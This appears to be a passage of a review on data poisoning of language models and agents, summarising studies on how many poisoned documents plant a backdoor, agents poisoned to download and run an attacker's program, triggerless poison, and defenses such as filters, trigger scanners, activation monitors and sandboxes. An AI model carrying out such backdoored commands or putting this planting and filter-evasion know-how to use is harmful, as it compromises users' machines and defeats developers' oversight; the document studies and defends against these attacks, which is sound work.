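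Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Half of the models received 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing efficiently. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, received 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

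They measured the result by perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict. If $p_t$ is the probability that a model gives to token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's continuation by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each token is as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely tokens.

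With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with only 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be observed only after the model has learned to refuse them.

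They also tried a subtler response, in which the model switches from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

If an attacker placed 250 documents on the web, most would never reach a training set. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in. These comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poison. Graf and colleagues' estimate of the effort is therefore too simple, because it treats 250 as the number of comments an attacker needs.

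#### Why a count may matter more than a share

In the small classifier, the effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. Ten triggered examples among 100 clean ones shift the class average noticeably, but ten among 10,000 would hardly move it, because every clean example pulls the average back.

A language model instead learns what tends to follow a particular piece of text. Suppose a trigger appears in 250 documents and nonsense follows it every time. That pattern holds whether the rest of the collection has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, because the clean documents don't contain the trigger.

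This is a simplification, since a network uses the same parameters for many kinds of text and clean training can disturb what it has learned. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. They suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean data by learning from fewer examples. The model also needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when many of them arrived in the same training step, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

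The argument does not apply to poison that clean text contradicts. A model trained on a false claim about a vaccine also trains on accurate pages about it, so the share of false pages should matter more.

The biggest model tested was also much smaller than current commercial models, whose developers may train on trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. When they imitated safety training on a small scale by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the German backdoor almost disappeared, though other backdoors have survived such training.

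### Backdoors planted during fine-tuning

An attacker may also be able to poison the examples used in post-training, for instance by working for a contractor that writes them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. When they increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

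They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service that OpenAI offered its customers for fine-tuning. To make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula fitted to these results gives the attack success rate for $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$ as

$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

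By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate with 100,000 training examples than with 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well. Training settings mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

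Souly and colleagues say that the poison hardly affected the model's other abilities, but one of their tests complicates this. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, a model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 got 75%, and one fine-tuned without poison got 50%. Much of the loss therefore came from the fine-tuning, so a developer who noticed it would have no reason to suspect an attack.

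### Agents that run the attacker's command

Command-line agents turn a user's request into commands and run them on a computer, so a poisoned agent can do more harm than a chatbot that outputs gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such an agent give a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

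They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison rate was 0.1%, or about half a million short documents. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, in three steps: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and practice on automatically scored command-line tasks.

#### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

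Some of the poisoned documents were made-up conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. Others stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary prose, as a technical manual or forum answer might, without an example conversation. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of both kinds so that the model would not tie the rule to one setting.

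They also used two triggers: a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, and any file path containing a certain company's name. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. The table gives the results after all the clean post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
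|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | State the rule | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary file path | Demonstrate it | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | State the rule | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Demonstrate it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stated rules worked better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like what the agent will later do. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which clean conversations in post-training then overwrite. A stated rule may work more like a fact, which clean training on computer use would not correct and which the model can apply in a conversation format absent from the poisoned text. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

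Prose is also harder to filter than fake conversations, which have recognisable formatting. But all the poisoned documents contained essentially the same command, and half a million repetitions of one unfamiliar web address might attract attention.

#### Who supplies the trigger

As in most backdoor attacks, the attacker needs access twice, first to plant the poisoned text and later to put the rare string where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a support ticket. Hu and colleagues imitated the second step by attaching a short message containing the string to an unrelated task.

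When the trigger is a file path, the victim supplies it, since an employee of the targeted company might type such a path in a routine request. The attacker then needs access only to the training data but cannot control when the backdoor activates. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that did, so the model had learned the general pattern.

The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% comes partly from the prompts, not only from the triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a program is a plausible answer to many of those. Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install software from the prompts with the rare string, so the attacker's command was out of place in all of them.

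In the controls, poisoned models never gave the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and unpoisoned models never gave it on any prompt. Neither control shows how a poisoned model would respond to a setup request that mentions a different company's path.

Counting a prompt as a success after any of 32 attempts also raises the figures. With one attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the command 50.9% of the time for file paths and 1.8% for the rare string. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance, the rate over 32 attempts would be

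$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 44\%$$

The measured rate was 10.5%, so a few prompts must have produced most of the successes. The 32-attempt figure is relevant when an attacker can reach many users and needs only one success. The one-attempt figure is more informative about the risk in a single request.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the agents' answers contained the command but did not run it. Another language model judged that more than 90% of the commands would have worked. An actual agent might still not run one, for example if its software screens commands first.

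#### Does a near-constant count hold for agents?

Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison, using stated rules. In a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, gave a success rate of 1.4% with the rare string. The rate without the trigger was zero, so the backdoor had apparently survived, but this result comes from a single training run. The next table gives the rare string's success rate in every run with reduced poison. In these runs, larger models also had larger training sets.

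| Model and training set | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Although 250 documents reliably planted the gibberish backdoor, the same number gave 0.0% at all three sizes with the file path, and 2,500 documents also gave 0.0% at the two sizes tested.

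The two sets of results are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for one simple response did not grow with the size of the model, but another response may need a different number. Giving an exact command in a suitable setting is harder to learn than producing nonsense, and this backdoor also had to survive post-training. Its documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250.

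The agent results don't confirm a constant count either. With 50,000 documents, the success rate ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%, with the middle-sized model highest. Chance may explain much of this. Even at a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's three runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The comparison with lower rates used the 20.0% run, so the drop to 1.4% looks steeper than it would from the three-run average of 10.5%. Testing whether a constant count applies here would require several runs at each number of documents.

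### Poison that never contains the trigger

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned text can plant a backdoor in a language model even when neither the trigger nor the planted response appears in the training data. A developer therefore can't rely on searching the data for either one. The method was meant to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds other text to the dataset that leads the model to connect them.

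To find this text, Bouaziz and colleagues adapted gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had used on images, by replacing the mislabelled target with the secret pair. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the owner cannot follow a gradient directly. Instead, they gave each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusted these probabilities by gradient steps, and then drew tokens from them.

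To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model trained without the poisoned text would include a given random token about 0.04% of the time. The chance of this happening for all of four separate secrets is about 3 in 100 trillion. In one test, poisoning 0.003% of the training tokens, or about 290 passages counting repeats, was enough to produce that level of evidence in a model with 360 million parameters.

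The method worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters without lowering their scores on standard tests. Unlike Hu and colleagues' attacker, the attacker here must know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. The results show that a search for the trigger can miss a backdoor, but not that an attacker could plant a harmful command this way, because the secret was a long random prompt with a response of at most a few tokens in the main tests.

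### False claims and biased answers

Poison can also change a language model's answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than clean models to repeat medical errors, but did just as well on the usual medical tests.

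This is error-raising poisoning with a narrow aim. Testing reveals poison that lowers overall accuracy, but these tests did not cover the mistakes that this poison caused. A patient could encounter those mistakes without anyone choosing a special input.

Graf and colleagues tested a milder form of poisoning, using comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 52.5% after clean pretraining and 63.7% when roughly 10,000 short comments of this kind made up 0.001% of the tokens. A hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5%.

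Fine-tuning the models on clean instructions removed most of the effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter model then favoured the chosen company 53.6% to 54.6% of the time, depending on the amount of poison, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models kept the backdoor better. The kind of poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 questions and answers many times, whereas Hu and colleagues stated their rule in many different documents. Clean text also contains plenty about Boeing and Airbus but nothing about the rare string.

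### Deliberate spoiling outside the laboratory

All the poisoned models described above came from experiments, but some artists and website owners openly try to spoil data that AI companies collect without permission. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced these efforts through 931,640 Reddit posts and then looked for the results in public training data.

The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers released in January 2024. It alters pictures slightly so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a generator's response to a chosen prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days, but that does not show how many altered pictures reached a training set or harmed a commercial model. Later work found that such protections weaken when model developers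 adapt their training or process the pictures first, sometimes just by enlarging them.

Other tools target text. Nepenthes, from January 2025, is a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to slow them down. Poison Fountain, which began in December 2025, is meant to damage models. It generates text and code containing deliberate mistakes, which website owners can serve to crawlers. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them, including a fluent sports report about a baseball team that does not exist.

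Some of this material has reached public collections. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's own tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so these captures are not evidence that many website owners have adopted the tools. Zhang and colleagues also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a published training set, after searching more than 443 million of its documents.

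Filtering would not reliably remove Poison Fountain's output. A public set of code filters kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary code. Three sets of text filters kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the poisoned prose.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The result with 250 documents is a poor basis for predicting it, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's mistakes vary between documents, and accurate text elsewhere on the web contradicts many of them.

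## 2023 to 2026: protecting language models and agents

The developer of a language model can try to keep poisoned text out of the training data, remove its effects through later training, search the finished model for a backdoor, or limit the harm a backdoored model can do.

### Records, fixed copies and filters

A provenance record shows where each document came from and when the developer collected it. The record doesn't identify poisoned documents, but if a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can find and delete everything it supplied, then retrain the model.

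To stop attackers from swapping files after a dataset is published, the publisher computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Developers then reject downloads whose hashes don't match. Six dataset maintainers adopted this check after a warning from Carlini and colleagues. It doesn't detect poison that was already in a file when the publisher computed the hash.

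The remaining poison has to be filtered out, and a filter can miss very little of it. If $N$ poisoned documents reach the filter and $m$ are enough to plant the backdoor, the filter must remove a share greater than

$$1-\frac{m}{N}$$

If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter must catch more than 90% of them. If 25,000 reach it, it must catch more than 99%. These figures are only illustrative, because the number needed varies with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish response with 250 documents, but Hu and colleagues barely planted a command with 2,500 shorter ones.

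Ordinary quality filters may already remove most of what an attacker posts. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected 94.5% of the pages carrying their comments. But the attacker chooses $N$ and can post more to compensate. A filter's average catch rate can also mislead, because the documents in one attack tend to resemble each other, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective poison, prose about ordinary file paths, gives a filter little to detect.

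Souly and colleagues note that defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents. This gives developers one advantage. A developer who keeps the training data can search it again whenever someone discovers a new kind of poison.

### Clean training after the poison

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the results vary widely. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor that made it switch to German weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, although the backdoor had worked almost every time before the clean training, whichever way they mixed it.

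In another run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers the rate only about as much as going from 10 to 100. Clean training also made this backdoor harder to discover by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on text that only resembled the trigger, but these mistakes soon became rare, while much of the backdoor remained.

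Clean fine-tuning worked better against a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned examples first and only harmless ones afterwards, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples. Examples that directly oppose the backdoor work much faster. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But a developer has to guess what the attacker planted before writing such examples.

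Hu and colleagues measured how often attacks on their agents succeeded after each stage of clean post-training. The table gives the rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
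| File path, one attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, one attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective, even though all its examples were clean. Hu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests, which it had not learned in pretraining. The later stages made little difference. For the file path, results changed much less between those stages than between training runs, where they ranged from 83.8% to 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

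In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning restored a poisoned agent's performance on clean tasks without weakening its backdoor.

#### Why the results differ

The amount of clean training can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents for five passes over about 144,000 clean examples, roughly seven times the amount that removed the backdoor from Llama. The way the attacker plants the backdoor probably matters more. Hu and colleagues planted theirs with half a million varied documents during pretraining, whereas the Llama backdoor came from a much smaller set of fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes relatively few of the model's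 parameters, which might make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

It also matters whether the clean data contradicts the backdoor. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose it scores an input as $s=w_1x_1+w_2t+b$, where $t$ is the strength of the trigger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,t$$

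Clean examples have $t=0$, so this gradient is zero and training on them doesn't change $w_2$. A triggered example with the correct label changes $w_2$ directly. A language model uses the same parameters for all text, so clean training can still slowly weaken its backdoor, as in Pythia. Teaching a model to answer German questions in English works directly against the German backdoor, even without the trigger. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data seems to have worked against their rule in this way.

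### Recovering unknown triggers

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data. It can search the model itself for a trigger, but the methods that reconstruct triggers for image classifiers are hard to apply to language models because they have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and can give an enormous number of different answers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduced the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

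1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal activity and answers change.
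4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

The third step uses three signs of a trigger: the output becomes more predictable, it differs greatly from the output without the candidate string, and the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. To measure the last of these, the scanner uses the model's attention weights. The weight $\bar A_{ij}$, averaged over several layers, shows how much the token at position $i$ draws on the token at position $j$. If the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ positions, the prompt's average attention to it is

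$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

A low value suggests a trigger. When a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the value is close to zero, since the answer doesn't depend on what the user asked. This signal is weaker when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, and the Phi-4 models were less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response.

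#### How often the scanner worked

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests of a backdoor scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the researchers scanned 47 backdoored versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. They detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed response when triggered (88%) and had no false alarms on 13 clean models. For the other six, which were trained to write insecure code, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all.

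Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 trials. A site that hosts thousands of models would need a much larger test before relying on the scanner to reject any.

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger or the planted response, and it requires no further training. But it needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It also assumes that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and memorised some of the poison. The published results therefore don't show that it would find Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which came from pretraining. It would have even less memorised poison to find if the training data never contained the trigger, as in *Winter Soldier*. Microsoft recommends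 using the scanner alongside other defences.

A developer cannot count on every backdoor responding to partial triggers. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models seldom responded to text that resembled the trigger without matching it, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near matches. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues raise the broader concern that a detector's high accuracy on standard tests may not carry over to backdoors planted in other ways.

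#### Triggers that are topics or situations

Some triggers are not fixed strings. A backdoor might respond to any message that expresses a certain opinion, for example. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in a model with a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of it. They propose comparing the suspect model with a public one that the developer believes is clean. The developer fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. If $h_l^{r}(x)$ and $h_l^{s}(x)$ are the activity of the clean reference and the suspect at layer $l$ on a new prompt $x$, the prompt's score is

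$$\sum_l \|h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\|_2$$

The reference model has learned to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts but not on triggered ones, so a high score suggests hidden behaviour. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, and a person can read the highest-scoring prompts and try to work out what they have in common.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. On a scale where 1 means the ten highest-ranked groups are the most relevant ones in the right order, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoors, against about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. They describe the prompts as chosen without knowledge of the triggers, but also say they deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. The ranking would help a developer less if their collection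 lacked them.

Knowing what a backdoor makes a model do doesn't make its trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues had this knowledge when they tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the prompt indicating a certain year. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Screening inputs and watching the model

After deployment, a developer can screen each input for strange text. A filter that flags very improbable tokens might catch a rare trigger string, but it would also raise false alarms, because ordinary input contains plenty of odd text, such as product codes and misspellings. It would probably miss a trigger that is a normal file path. *Kerkoporta* mentions a trigger based on the length of the input, which leaves no phrase for a filter to detect.

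Defenders could also monitor the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers. Some of the features that detected a trigger also did not control the response, so switching those features off might not stop the response.

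*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that identified when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without examples of the trigger. Given a random triggered input and a random ordinary one, the detectors scored the triggered input higher more than 99% of the time. The paper cautions that this may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known detector.

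### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions, because developers can't guarantee clean data. They mention giving the agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege), running its commands in an isolated environment (a sandbox), and permitting only approved commands (an allow-list). They also mention asking a person to confirm risky commands and using a separate classifier to screen each command before it runs.

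These limits work even if nobody has identified the trigger. A trigger can be almost any text, but the agent can only harm the user's computer by acting, and there are far fewer kinds of dangerous action than possible triggers. An agent without network access can't download the attacker's program, whatever it has just read. If the restriction holds, it also protects against mistakes and malicious instructions unrelated to poisoning.

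These defenses make the agent less useful. Installing software often involves downloading a program and running it, so a rule that blocks this also blocks legitimate work. Someone has to maintain an allow-list, and a sandbox may lack the files or connections a task needs. Asking for confirmation takes the user's time and gives weaker protection when the harmful command looks normal, as it would after the setup requests that trigger the file-path backdoor.

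Even a careful reviewer will make mistakes if the agent produces enough harmful commands. Let $p$ be the chance that a triggered request leads to a harmful command and $q$ the chance that the reviewer approves it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one command gets through in $k$ requests is

$$1-(1-pq)^k$$

Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of $p=0.509$ for one attempt. At that rate, if a reviewer approves one harmful command in 100, the chance that at least one is approved is 15% after 32 requests and 92% after 500. A sandbox that can't reach the attacker's server doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, so it makes sense to use firm restrictions where possible and save confirmation for the few actions that need it.

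Restricting an agent's commands doesn't help much when the harm lies in its ordinary output. A coding agent in a sandbox can still write a program with a hidden flaw, which the user may later run outside it. Catching the flaw would require reviewing and testing the code. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write flawed code as durably as it can make one produce a fixed command.

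### Guidance and legal duties

Government guidance concentrates on protecting data. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a non-binding information sheet, *AI Data Security*, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record provenance, check files with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also suggests asking suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data, though such a certificate can't cover poison that nobody has found.

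Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components, and to evasion attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't set a required detection rate or prescribe a particular defence.

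This duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. It postponed the duty to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts. A general coding agent would usually fall outside both groups, even if it could run commands on its user's computer.
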